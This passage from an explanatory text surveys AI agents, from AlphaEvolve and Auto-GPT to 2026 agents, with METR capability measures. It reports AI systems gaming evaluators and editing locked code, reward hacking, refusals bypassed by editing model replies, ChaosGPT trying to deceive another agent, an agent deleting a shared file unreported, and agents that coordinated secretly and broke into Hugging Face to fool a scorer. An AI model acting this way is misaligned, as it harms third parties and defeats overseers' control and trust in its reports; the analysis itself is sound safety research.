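The user marks the parts of a codebase that AlphaEvolve may change. The language model returns each edit as a passage to find and a passage to replace it with. Gemini Flash is fast and supplies most of the ideas, while Gemini Pro supplies fewer but better ones. Optimising several scores often helps even when the user cares about only one, perhaps because programs that excel in different ways give the model more varied examples to work from.

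To test whether the evolutionary search mattered, Novikov and colleagues ran a version of AlphaEvolve that always showed the model the starting program instead of its improved descendants. This version did worse on both problems they tried, so the results do not come from the language model alone.

### Records in mathematics and savings at Google

The textbook method for multiplying two 4-by-4 matrices (grids of numbers) takes 64 multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that takes 49. AlphaEvolve found one that takes 48 and works for complex numbers. Saving one multiplication matters because computers can apply such a method to blocks of a larger matrix, then to blocks within those blocks, so the saving grows with the size of the matrix. Earlier methods with fewer than 49 multiplications cannot be applied to blocks in this way. AlphaEvolve found the new method by evolving a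 program that searches for multiplication methods, and it set records for 14 matrix sizes in total.

Google also used AlphaEvolve on its data centres, where software called Borg assigns jobs to machines. If a machine runs out of memory while its processor is half idle, the spare processor capacity is wasted. AlphaEvolve produced a formula of a few lines for ranking the machines that could take a job, using a simulator of past workloads as the evaluator. Measurements after Google adopted the formula showed that it recovers an average of 0.7 per cent of the company's worldwide computing resources. Borg applies the formula only to machines that can run the job, so a bad ranking could waste capacity but not send a job to an unsuitable machine.

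In a third result, AlphaEvolve improved a kernel (a small, heavily used piece of code) that multiplies matrices during Gemini's training. It found a better way to divide the work, which made the kernel 23 per cent faster on average and cut Gemini's total training time by 1 per cent.

Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, including the mathematician Terence Tao, then tested AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025). According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), AlphaEvolve slightly improved on the best known solution to 23 problems, equalled it on 36 and fell short on the other eight. Gómez-Serrano told the magazine that an expert might have obtained any one of the results in a few months. The team got comparable results in a day or two per problem, often without being experts in the field.

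Human knowledge still made a large difference. AlphaEvolve did much better when a specialist wrote its instructions, and on one problem it found a far better construction after the researchers just told it that one was possible. Georgiev and colleagues concluded that it excels at results already within reach of current mathematics and is probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new idea. AlphaEvolve searches for examples, such as a large cap set, and cannot by itself prove that no larger one exists. General models have since produced much more ambitious proofs.

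The use of such systems widened in 2026. Google DeepMind's review of AlphaEvolve's first year, *AlphaEvolve* (2026), reports that the system reduced errors in detecting genetic variants by 30 per cent and produced quantum circuits with a tenth of the previous error. The company chose which successes to include, so the review gives little idea of how often AlphaEvolve fails. Outside Google, *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) used OpenEvolve, an open-source imitation of AlphaEvolve, to improve bounds in another branch of combinatorics. Another open system, *CodeEvolve* (2025), matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks.

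### The profile

The language model inside AlphaEvolve is general, but each run works only on the task that the evaluator scores. The system is broader than AlphaZero because a user can switch it from matrix multiplication to data-centre scheduling within hours. It is narrower than a chatbot because it only works on problems whose solutions can be scored automatically. Its capability varies by problem and sometimes exceeds the best known human result. Repeated selection pushes scores up, so the language model does not have to plan beyond its next edit.

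This profile does not prevent misuse. Google has offered AlphaEvolve to all its cloud customers since July 2026, as Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius (2026) announced in *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*. Anyone can also download the open versions. An attacker could write an evaluator that scores malicious software by how many virus scanners miss it, and the search would improve that software as it improves a scheduling formula. The language model might refuse, which AlphaFold cannot do, but a prompt with only an innocuous-looking function and a number to raise would contain little evidence of misuse.

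### Whether the loop is an agent

Google DeepMind's launch post, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), calls the system an "evolutionary coding agent". The label has some merit under the definition of agency used here. A run can last for days and produce tens of thousands of programs. Each step depends on the results of earlier ones, the search abandons approaches that stop producing improvements, and the steps together reach an outcome that a single call to the model would be unlikely to reach.

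In the blog post *math discovery at scale*, Tao describes AlphaEvolve more modestly, as a variant of traditional optimisation tools. The language model sees a few programs, writes an edit and keeps no memory of it. The software that picks programs follows a formula and cannot predict whether a weak program will lead to a strong one. Natural selection similarly produced the eye without planning it.

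Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues provide some evidence for the second view in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026). They recorded 121 runs of four systems similar to AlphaEvolve and found that about 30 per cent of the lines of code added during a search were identical to lines deleted earlier in the same search. A programmer who remembered the earlier work would probably repeat it less often. Most of each run also went into branches that contributed nothing to the final program, and the most common kind of edit adjusted numbers in existing code.

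The loop has no planner, but it could still be an agent, because an agent need not look far ahead. It has more agency than AlphaFold, because it responds to the results of what it tries, and less than AlphaZero, because it does not anticipate them. A more important difference from AlphaZero for safety is that AlphaZero can only move a piece, while every candidate in an evolutionary search is a program that runs on a real computer. If a candidate could raise its score by deleting a file or contacting another machine, selection would favour it. The sandbox, the restricted environment in which the software runs candidates, is meant to prevent this, and if it fails, the simplicity of the search offers no protection.

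The case against calling these systems agents also weakens as developers replace the single call to a language model with something more independent, because parts of the system may then plan even if the outer loop does not. *Finding faster quantum algorithms with agents and formal verification* (Shirobokov, Jaderberg and Babbush, 2026) describes using teams of agents to improve quantum algorithms.

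### Candidates that exploit the evaluator

Selection favours programs that score well, even when they do so because of a fault in the evaluator. Georgiev and colleagues observed this "cheating phenomenon" in AlphaEvolve. In some problems, a solution had to satisfy a condition everywhere, such as a curve staying above zero, but the evaluator checked only a finite number of points. A curve can dip below zero between those points and still pass.

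In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026) studied 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments over three months. AlphaEvolve cannot modify the evaluator, but candidates could still get incorrect high scores, for instance by returning a type of data the evaluator was not written to handle. The mathematicians often had to diagnose such failures and revise the problem before they got a meaningful answer.

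The best-documented cases come from *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026). The researchers used OpenEvolve to design rules for what a language model should drop from its working memory when space runs short. Their evaluator did not check that a rule kept no more entries than the memory budget allowed, and the search found a program that exploited this. They added the check, corrected the affected programs and reran the tests. In a later run, the search raised its score by changing code that was supposed to be locked. OpenEvolve marks such code with comments, but it did not enforce the marks when applying edits, and its standard prompt to the language model did not mention them. The researchers discarded that result and reported an earlier program from the run.

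The second case shows most clearly that gaming a measure does not require an agent that intends to cheat. The prompt gave the model no rule to break. It suggested a change, the change raised the score, and the software kept it. With enough candidates, even a rare accident becomes likely. If one candidate in 10,000 happened to exploit a fault, a run of 30,000 independent candidates would contain at least one with a probability of

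1 − 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 95 per cent

Its high score would then make it a parent of many later programs. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) warns that one such candidate can dominate the selection of parents and make the rest of the search meaningless.

These cases leave open whether language models ever cheat knowingly inside an evolutionary search. A model that understands code may recognise a weak evaluator and write a program to exploit it, as o1-preview did with the chess files. The stored program would look the same whether or not the model intended the exploit. But selection alone can produce exploits, so training a more honest model would not remove the problem. *Effective Harness Engineering* instead uses a separate AI agent to read each successful candidate and bar suspected cheats from becoming parents. AlphaEvolve's interface also scans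 the user's evaluator for known weaknesses before an expensive run begins.

A milder form of the problem is harder to spot because no single program looks like a trick. Pelleriti and colleagues retested programs written for coding contests on private tests that the search had never used. Two of the four systems overfitted on at least 30 per cent of the problems, meaning that they adapted to the public tests at the expense of general performance. On one problem, a system's public score rose while its private result fell by 1,610 rating points.

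A company that deploys an evolved program based only on its score therefore risks an accident. Google took more care with at least one change, which sped up the code for a central operation in language models by 32 per cent. AlphaEvolve's evaluator compared each version with the original on random inputs, and human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for every possible input.

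### Speeding up the development of general AI

Gemini, working through AlphaEvolve, had sped up the training of its own successors by finding the faster training kernel. This is a modest example of the self-improvement that researchers have long worried could accelerate. A 100-day training run would finish about one day sooner. The kernel probably took up about a twentieth of the training time, since making it 23 per cent faster saved only 1 per cent of the total. Even a kernel that took no time at all would save only another 3 or 4 per cent. Novikov and colleagues call the gains "moderate" and say the feedback that improves the next version of AlphaEvolve takes months.

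AlphaEvolve's contribution has grown since then. According to Google DeepMind's 2026 review, engineers now regularly use it to design the company's next AI chips, and the payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models. AlphaEvolve also works better with better language models, which makes it more useful for improving the next ones. The published figures do not show how much these uses have accelerated AI development overall, and adding up the savings on separate components would not give that total.

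The loop is unlikely to escape human control, because it has no representation of its operators and no aim beyond a score they chose. But if it helps a company build highly capable general agents sooner, it adds to whatever loss-of-control risk those agents bring and leaves less time to prepare for them. The same is true of compilers and chip-design programs, which nobody calls dangerous, and that is a fair reason not to treat AlphaEvolve as a hazard in itself. Its contribution is harder to ignore, though, because people can apply it to a new bottleneck as soon as they write an evaluator, and it did kernel work in days that would have taken engineers months.

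Evolutionary search can also help with safety work, but perhaps less easily, because nobody has an automatic score for a model's honesty that is as reliable as a measurement of a program's speed. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) used AlphaEvolve to design probes, small classifiers that monitor a language model by reading its internal activity. The search independently found designs similar to the researchers' own. But it also exploited faults in its evaluation, and the evolved probes improved less on the final tests than during the search.

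## Auto-GPT and other early agent programs: broad, autonomous and weak

In AlphaEvolve, the language model suggests edits and ordinary software controls what happens to them. Auto-GPT, an open-source program that the game developer Toran Bruce Richards released in March 2023, leaves more decisions to the model. The user types in a goal, and the model chooses one action after another until it marks the goal as complete or someone stops it. A few days later, the venture investor Yohei Nakajima published a simpler program called BabyAGI.

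Auto-GPT and similar programs could attempt, unsupervised, almost anything a person does at a computer, but they finished very little. They are therefore a test of the opening claims that an agent is dangerous whatever its other properties and that a weak system is safe.

### How the loop works

Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, describe a scaffold much like Auto-GPT's. They worked at ARC Evals, a research group that has since renamed itself METR. Their scaffold repeats this cycle:

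1. **Goal.** The scaffold sends the model a prompt that contains the goal and the commands the model may use, such as running code or searching the web.
2. **Plan.** The model writes down its reasoning about what to do next.
3. **Tool call.** The model writes a command in a fixed format, and the scaffold runs it.
4. **Observation.** The scaffold collects the result, such as a web page or an error message.
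5. **Memory.** The scaffold adds the reasoning, the command and the result to the prompt, and saves long results in a file.
6. **Next step.** The scaffold sends the longer prompt to the model, and the cycle continues.

In one run, GPT-4 had to phone a number and speak a set phrase through Twilio, an internet telephone service. It wrote a short Python program and a command to run it, but the computer had no command called "python". GPT-4 then wrote that it would try "python3" instead, and the call went through. It chose a different command because the error message was now part of its prompt; its weights had not changed. The model has no goal of its own that lasts from one prompt to the next, so the scaffold also includes the user's goal in every prompt.

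In Auto-GPT's version of this cycle, the model also criticises its own plan at each step and can retrieve older results from a long-term memory (Yang, Yue and He, 2023, *Auto-GPT for Online Decision Making*). Auto-GPT normally asks the user to approve each action, but a setting called continuous mode turns these requests off, which raises the program's autonomy without changing its agency.

BabyAGI is built around a list of tasks. Belcic and Stryker explain in *What is BabyAGI?* that it uses a language model to carry out a task, create new ones based on the result and reorder the list. It stores the results in a database that can find text by meaning. The program took only about 100 lines of code, according to noze's *BabyAGI*. But the original version had no tools. LangChain's *BabyAGI User Guide* says it could "pretend to execute" tasks, so if the list called for market research, the model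 wrote what such research might contain. It had little agency until other developers connected it to the internet, because it got no results from the outside world. Its list could also grow faster than the program worked through it. In an example from the software company SEP, a list about neural networks reached 19 tasks, including drug discovery, climate modelling and autonomous weapons.

Yang and colleagues ran Auto-GPT with four language models on two simulated tests, without any new training. They gave each model only the goal, a description of the possible actions and one to three examples. ALFWorld consists of household chores described in text, such as heating a mug and putting it on the countertop. In WebShop, the program has to find a product that matches a description. For comparison, they also included programs trained specifically for each test.

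| System | ALFWorld, 134 chores | WebShop, 50 purchases |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-GPT with GPT-4 | 49% | 24% |
| Auto-GPT with GPT-3.5 | 8% | 12% |
| Auto-GPT with Claude | 8% | 14% |
| Auto-GPT with Vicuna, an open model | 0% | 0% |
| Program trained for the test | 31% | 23% |

With GPT-4, the loop clearly beat the specially trained program at chores and roughly matched it at shopping. Vicuna failed at shopping because it could not write commands in the required format, so the loop needs a model that follows instructions reliably. Ordinary post-training seems to help with this. Kinniment and colleagues found that the released version of GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained further to be helpful and harmless, completed a few more tasks than an earlier version, although the two versions ran in slightly different scaffolds.

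### How one run went wrong

Kinniment and colleagues' hardest tasks included a phishing attack in which the agent had to trick a Harvard student into revealing a password. The student had agreed to take part, and a human overseer was ready to intercept any emails. The agent was GPT-4 in a scaffold that let it pass subtasks to new copies of itself.

The agent first asked a copy of itself to research the student, but didn't mention that the student was at Harvard. The copy could not see the original instructions, and it researched someone else with the same name. The agent then drafted an email based on the wrong person's interests. Next it described Harvard's login page in words and used the description to build an imitation, but the imitation looked nothing like the original. Finally it tried to find a host for the page, using an invented email address instead of the account it had been given.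 A security check stopped it at the first company, and at the second it repeatedly clicked the wrong part of the page until the run ended.

The agent took more than a hundred actions in this run, many of them sensible. It failed because it lost an important fact when it delegated the research, did not notice, and later got stuck in a loop. Loops were common, and for one of the four agents in the study they ended more than half of its failed tasks.

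Limited memory probably contributed to the loops. When the prompt grew too long, the simplest scaffold in the study dropped the earliest actions, so the model still had the goal but no longer had a full record of what it had tried. Text prediction may also encourage loops, because seeing the same command three times in a row can make a model more likely to predict it a fourth time. Loops also cost money. OpenAI charged at least 3 cents per 1,000 tokens of GPT-4 prompt, so sending a 6,000-token prompt 200 times would have cost at least $36.

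GPT-4 also refused to continue ten times during the phishing run. Because Kinniment and colleagues wanted to measure ability rather than willingness, the overseers replaced each refusal with a sentence agreeing to plan the task, and the model usually carried on. Anyone who controls a scaffold that allows such edits can do the same, so refusals are weak protection against a determined user.

### ChaosGPT

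In April 2023, a user gave a modified version of Auto-GPT, which the user named ChaosGPT, five goals: destroy humanity, establish global dominance, cause chaos and destruction, control people through manipulation, and attain immortality. The user then turned on continuous mode. Republic World's *What is ChaosGPT, the evil twin of AutoGPT* reports that this required accepting a warning that the program might "carry out actions you would not usually authorize". ChaosGPT used GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's official service, according to The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI*.

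According to Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to ‘Destroy Humanity’*, ChaosGPT planned to find the most destructive weapons available and searched Google for them. It learned about the Tsar Bomba, a Soviet nuclear bomb tested in 1961, and decided to tweet about it to attract followers. It then started a second AI agent to do more research. When the second agent replied that it was focused on peace, ChaosGPT planned to deceive it and told it to ignore its programming. When that failed, ChaosGPT went back to searching Google. By the time Vice published its article, the program's only effect on the world had been two tweets from an account with 19 followers.

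ChaosGPT was an attempt at misuse, since a person supplied the goal and could have stopped the program at any time. OpenAI could also have cut off its access to the model. Its attempt to deceive another agent is the most interesting part, because nobody had asked for that step. This is weak evidence about GPT-3.5's own tendencies, though, because a prompt with that name and those goals invites the model to write a familiar kind of villain. A more competent model playing the same role might still have done some damage.

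### What tests in 2023 measured

Kinniment and colleagues tested how close such agents were to "autonomous replication and adaptation". An agent with this ability could earn money, buy computing power, install copies of itself on new machines and switch strategies when one failed, all without human help. The team built four agents from GPT-4 and Claude and gave them the same 12 tasks, most of them considerably easier than replication. A person judged the results.

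The agents completed nine of the 48 attempts and partly completed three. All four found a password in a computer's files. Two made a phone call, two found an election figure on Wikipedia and one listed the BBC's most-read articles. No agent completed any of the other eight tasks, which included counting the dogs in a picture and installing an open language model on a rented server. One agent created a Bitcoin wallet and then got stuck in a loop trying to find the wallet's credentials. The results show how far the agents were from replicating, but Kinniment and colleagues reported no human score for comparison.

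Two other tests from 2023 do include human scores. *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu et al., 2023) built working copies of an online shop, a discussion forum, a site for software projects and a system for managing a shop. It set 812 tasks, such as finding out when a user last bought shampoo, and checked whether the agent had achieved the result instead of comparing its clicks with a reference solution. The best GPT-4 agent completed 14 per cent of the tasks. Five computer science students completed 78 per cent of a sample of 170, taking less than two minutes per task on average.

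A small change in wording affected GPT-4's results in WebArena. Some of the tasks are impossible, so Zhou and colleagues first told the models to stop if they thought a task could not be done. GPT-4 then wrongly gave up on 55 per cent of the possible tasks. Removing the instruction raised its overall score from 12 to 14 per cent. GPT-3.5 tended to invent answers, repeat invalid actions or run out of steps.

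*GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) tested Auto-GPT itself. The benchmark has 466 questions with short factual answers that usually take several steps to find. One asks how many people enrolled in a particular clinical trial on acne, and the person who wrote it needed eight steps on a government website to find the answer. The questions have three levels of difficulty, based mainly on how many steps and tools they require. In the table, the overall figures for GPT-4 alone and Auto-GPT are averages weighted by the number of questions at each level.

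| Level | GPT-4 alone | Auto-GPT with GPT-4 | GPT-4 with tools chosen by a person | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (146 questions) | 9% | 14% | 30% | 94% |
| 2 (245 questions) | 3% | 0.4% | 10% | 92% |
| 3 (75 questions) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 87% |
| Overall | 4% | 5% | 15% | 92% |

The human score is somewhat inflated because Mialon and colleagues corrected or removed questions that their human testers answered differently, but the gap is still very large. Auto-GPT did hardly better than GPT-4 without any tools, and it took slightly longer than a human on the easiest questions. GPT-4 did about three times as well when a person chose its tools, so greater autonomy was associated with worse results in this test. Mialon and colleagues suspect that Auto-GPT's prompts and settings partly explain its poor results.

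### How small errors add up

Simple arithmetic explains much of the difficulty with long tasks. Suppose that a task has n steps, that the agent gets each step right with probability p, and that one mistake ruins the whole task. If the steps are independent, the chance of success is

pⁿ

An agent that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time has a 36 per cent chance (0.95²⁰) of completing a 20-step task.

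| Reliability per step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% |

An agent that fails most tasks may therefore need only a modest improvement at each step to complete most of them. If every WebArena task took 20 steps, GPT-4's score of 14 per cent would correspond to about 91 per cent reliability per step, and the human score of 78 per cent to about 99 per cent. The true number of steps varies, so these figures are only an illustration.

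The formula assumes that every mistake is fatal, so it underestimates the success rate of an agent that can notice and correct its mistakes. If the agent corrects a share r of them, the chance of an uncorrected mistake at each step falls from 1 − p to (1 − p)(1 − r). An agent that is right 95 per cent of the time and corrects four in five of its mistakes leaves a mistake uncorrected in 1 per cent of steps (0.05 × 0.2). Its chance of completing 20 steps rises from 36 to 82 per cent, the same as for an agent that is right 99 per cent of the time and corrects nothing.

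The agents in 2023 could recover from some errors. GPT-4 recovered from the missing "python" command, and in another run it corrected a file's permissions after a warning. Kinniment and colleagues observed that agents recovered best when error messages were informative. In the phishing run, the agent received no message that it had the wrong student, so the mistake spoiled the email that followed.

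The assumption that steps succeed or fail independently is also poor. An agent that cannot solve a step will often keep failing at it, as the loops show. Agents are also far more reliable at some kinds of step than at others. All four agents found the password but none completed any of the eight hardest tasks, and a single reliability figure cannot explain both results.

### Safe because they were weak

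These programs show that generality and agency were not enough to make a system dangerous at the time. Unlike AlphaZero, they could affect the world outside a game, since many could run commands and use the internet. Human approval and the models' refusals offered some protection, but ChaosGPT's user had turned off the requests for approval, and Kinniment and colleagues overrode the refusals. The agents still achieved almost nothing harmful, so in those cases their weakness alone was enough to prevent serious harm.

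Auto-GPT was broad in what it could attempt and in the small steps it could carry out, such as drafting an email, writing a short program or summarising a page. But it completed few tasks, so it was not general if generality also requires finishing long ones. Under that definition, Auto-GPT is not a counterexample to the claim that generality and agency are dangerous by themselves. However, the definition makes a high level of capability part of generality, so the claim is no longer about generality and agency alone.

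The agents' weakness gave much less protection against accidents. In another of the 12 tasks, an agent based on Claude had to ensure that its own scaffold would restart after a failure. Its prompt had also told it to survive for as long as possible. To test its work, it wrote a command to stop a process with "scaffolding" in its name, without checking what that process was. Kinniment and colleagues had given it only a simulated scaffold, but if the real one had been running on that machine, the agent would have shut itself down. On a company's server, a command like that could stop an important process.

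One lesson people drew from these programs in 2023 was that the alarm about agents was overblown. Tom's Hardware tried Auto-GPT and BabyAGI that April and could not find "a single practical use case where they do a good job". When a member of Auto-GPT's online community posted the ChaosGPT video with the comment "This is not funny", Vice's reporter disagreed, at least for the time being. These were fair judgements of the programs as they were. The programs' failures were also evidence against the idea that a goal and an internet connection would be enough to make a language model dangerous.

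The other lesson was that only the quality of the models limited these agents. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #2* agreed that ChaosGPT lacked the intelligence and the means to do harm, but called such agents a step towards dangerous autonomous AI because they limit human oversight. Fast Company Middle East's *Auto-GPT and BabyAGI* suggested more hopefully that agents could be a major milestone in putting language models to productive use. Kinniment and colleagues considered their agents far from able to replicate, but warned that their tests could not rule this out for the next generation of models.

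The second lesson has held up better. The table from Yang and colleagues gave early evidence for it, since replacing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 in the same loop raised the success rate at household chores from 8 to 49 per cent. By 2025, Claude Opus 4 in a general-purpose scaffold was answering 65 per cent of GAIA's public validation questions, according to *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025).

Better scaffolds also helped, so the model was not the only factor. *WebOperator* (2025) lists WebArena scores of 15 per cent for one scaffold and 35.5 per cent for another, both using GPT-4, though perhaps not the same version. *Tycho* (2026), a study of agents that learn unfamiliar games, evaluates the model and its scaffold as one system for this reason.

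A developer who argues that an agent is safe because it is weak is therefore relying on a weakness that a customer can reduce without any new training, by putting a better model into the same scaffold or a better scaffold around the same model. Kinniment and colleagues recommend that developers judge a planned model by the most powerful agent that people might build from it, allowing for likely advances in scaffolds and fine-tuning. This is much harder than testing an existing agent because developers must forecast what other people will build.

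## Later general agents: the same loop with a strong model

The general agents of 2025 and 2026 run the same loop as Auto-GPT and can attempt the same wide range of computer tasks. They complete far more of them, so they show how a broad agent behaves when it is more capable.

### Training on long tasks

The comparison with 2023 is imperfect because developers made their models stronger partly by training them to act. They now use reinforcement learning on multi-step tasks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes models that work in sandboxes, where they edit documents or run code and earn a reward for a good result. This training gives models practice at recovering from errors and trying another approach when the first fails, so it probably increases agency along with capability.

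Training of this kind can also reward cheating. In a case from OpenAI's technical report, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a flaw in the test set-up, copied the original into its answer and received a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely.

OpenAI also trains its models to share work with other agents, and developers have improved scaffolds since 2023. Any of these changes could explain why a 2026 agent behaves differently from Auto-GPT.

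### How METR measures capability

METR, the research group that ran the 2023 replication tests under its old name, summarises an agent's capability as a time horizon. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50 per cent horizon as the task length, measured by the time a human expert needs, at which the agent is expected to succeed half the time.

METR pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the agent six times on every task and fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones. One way to write such a curve is

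p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵇ)

where p is the agent's chance of success, t is the human time for the task, h is the horizon and b sets how steeply success falls. When t equals h, p is one half. With a two-hour horizon and b equal to 1, the agent has an 80 per cent chance on a 30-minute task and a 20 per cent chance on an eight-hour one.

In METR's original measurements, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 had a horizon of about five minutes. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, has a horizon of about 12 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which is more than 140 times as long. Metavert also reports METR's estimate that horizons have doubled about every 129 days since 2023, or grown roughly sevenfold a year. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of METR's January 2026 figures, estimates faster growth of about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It predicts that growth will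 slow once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable fraction of computing spending.

The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long an agent can run unattended. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean a 50% chance on every two-hour task. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

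Most of the tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program can score them. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole. So an agent with a 12-hour horizon may still be unable to do a day and a half of ordinary office work.

The estimates are least certain for long tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that only 31 of its 228 tasks take eight hours or more, and that METR measured human times for just five of these and estimated the rest. According to Metavert, reviewers judged at least 16 per cent of apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours to be illegitimate, so cheating can make an agent look more capable than it is.

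METR later published time horizons for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in April 2026 and for Claude Mythos Preview in May. Since May it has warned that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, and it lists no horizon for several newer models. The 12-hour figure for Claude Opus 4.6 therefore probably understates what agents could do by the end of the year.

### New proofs and TsviBT's claim

Mathematics gives a better idea of what current systems can do. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, October 2026) refutes two assumptions that computer scientists had relied on for decades. One was that finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero must take time that grows essentially as the square of the list's length. The new method lowers the exponent from 2 to 1.9992. An internal Anthropic model produced the proof, which Alman and Vassilevska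 Williams simplified and strengthened.

A month later, the start-up Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about when quantum computers can greatly outperform ordinary ones. The Quantum Insider reported that the company's research system, which ran an unreleased Anthropic model, found the proof on the third day of a run.

These results test a claim by the pseudonymous writer TsviBT that any performance by current AI has at most two of three qualities: it can be interesting (novel and useful), superhuman (better than people can do), or general (reflecting understanding that really applies across domains). In TsviBT's examples, AlphaFold's predictions are interesting and superhuman but not general. A language model's instant writing of a poem in which every word starts with "m" is superhuman and weakly general, but not interesting.

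The two proofs are clearly interesting, and they are superhuman in the sense that specialists had worked on the problems for years without success. This does not make the models better than mathematicians at everything mathematicians do. The dispute is about whether the proofs count as general. If a performance is general when the system behind it can do many other things, the claim is now false, because a language model that proves theorems can also write software and answer letters, whereas AlphaFold can only predict structures.

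TsviBT's definition is stricter because it concerns the understanding behind a performance. A defender could argue that models do well at proofs because proofs are easy to check, which suits reinforcement learning, and that the skill may not carry over to work without a clear right answer. METR's results on messy tasks give this some support. But nobody has a test for whether a proof came from understanding that would apply elsewhere, so what remains of the claim is very hard to check.

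### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark in which an agent must break into a program through a specified weakness and retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI ran each agent in its own sandbox and had turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability.

Some of the tasks were probably impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any of OpenAI's models, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents later discussed with each other. On 8 July, an agent stuck on one of the 198 left a request for help in a software service that all the sandboxes shared. Other agents found the request and replied, and they began using the service as a message board.

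METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts roughly 1,200 agents on the board and more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of these agents later attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran their own commands on dozens of its servers and took some private data and code. Agents also gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. After a security alert on 19 July, OpenAI began stopping the test runs, and the next day it connected the agents' activity to the attack on Hugging Face.

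The agents were apparently trying to pass the test. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, writes in a short summary that the agents found a way to work out any task's flag within four hours. But they had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym, and concluded that the scorer would also check whether they had obtained the flag through the intended weakness. They seem to have carried out most of the attack to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the agents could have submitted their flags on the first day, and breaking into Hugging Face did not raise their scores.

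Some of the agents recognised the problem in their written reasoning. One wrote that it should not do "unauthorized real infrastructure harm" and paused, but carried on after another agent posted "GO". Others left the board because they considered the attack unethical. Greenblatt reports that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, as opposed to the automatic scorer.

The investigators had six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 transcripts, too many to read, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could also redact the report, though METR says OpenAI removed nothing important without an explicit note. The main figures are probably sound. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* reports that OpenAI confirmed METR's count of attackers.

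These agents broke into a company when told to solve security puzzles, whereas ChaosGPT, which a user told to destroy humanity in 2023, got no further than posting two tweets. The agents behaved more like o1-preview, which altered the chess files when it could not win honestly. In both cases, a general model could not reach its goal by legitimate means but had access to something else that might help.

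Nobody directed the attack, so it was not misuse. It also falls short of loss of control as defined here, because OpenAI could still stop the runs when it decided to. But people had little control over these agents for 11 days, and the incident involved several abilities that loss of control would require, including escaping containment, attacking other computers and coordinating in secret.

OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" but also an outlier, since it combined impossible tasks, very long runs and contact between agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart. The main cause was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. These are good reasons not to expect the same from an ordinary coding assistant. The risk is greater for companies that run many agents, because broken tasks are common in real work and rare combinations of conditions eventually occur. Human mistakes also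 contributed. An OpenAI team had noticed agents using a message board in late May, and when a security alert led staff to another board in June, they decided to let the test continue.

### How often agents cheat

On 1 December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. One test measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, giving the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, Faisal (2026) writes that cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. One agent, asked to free space in a shared store, deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

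| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

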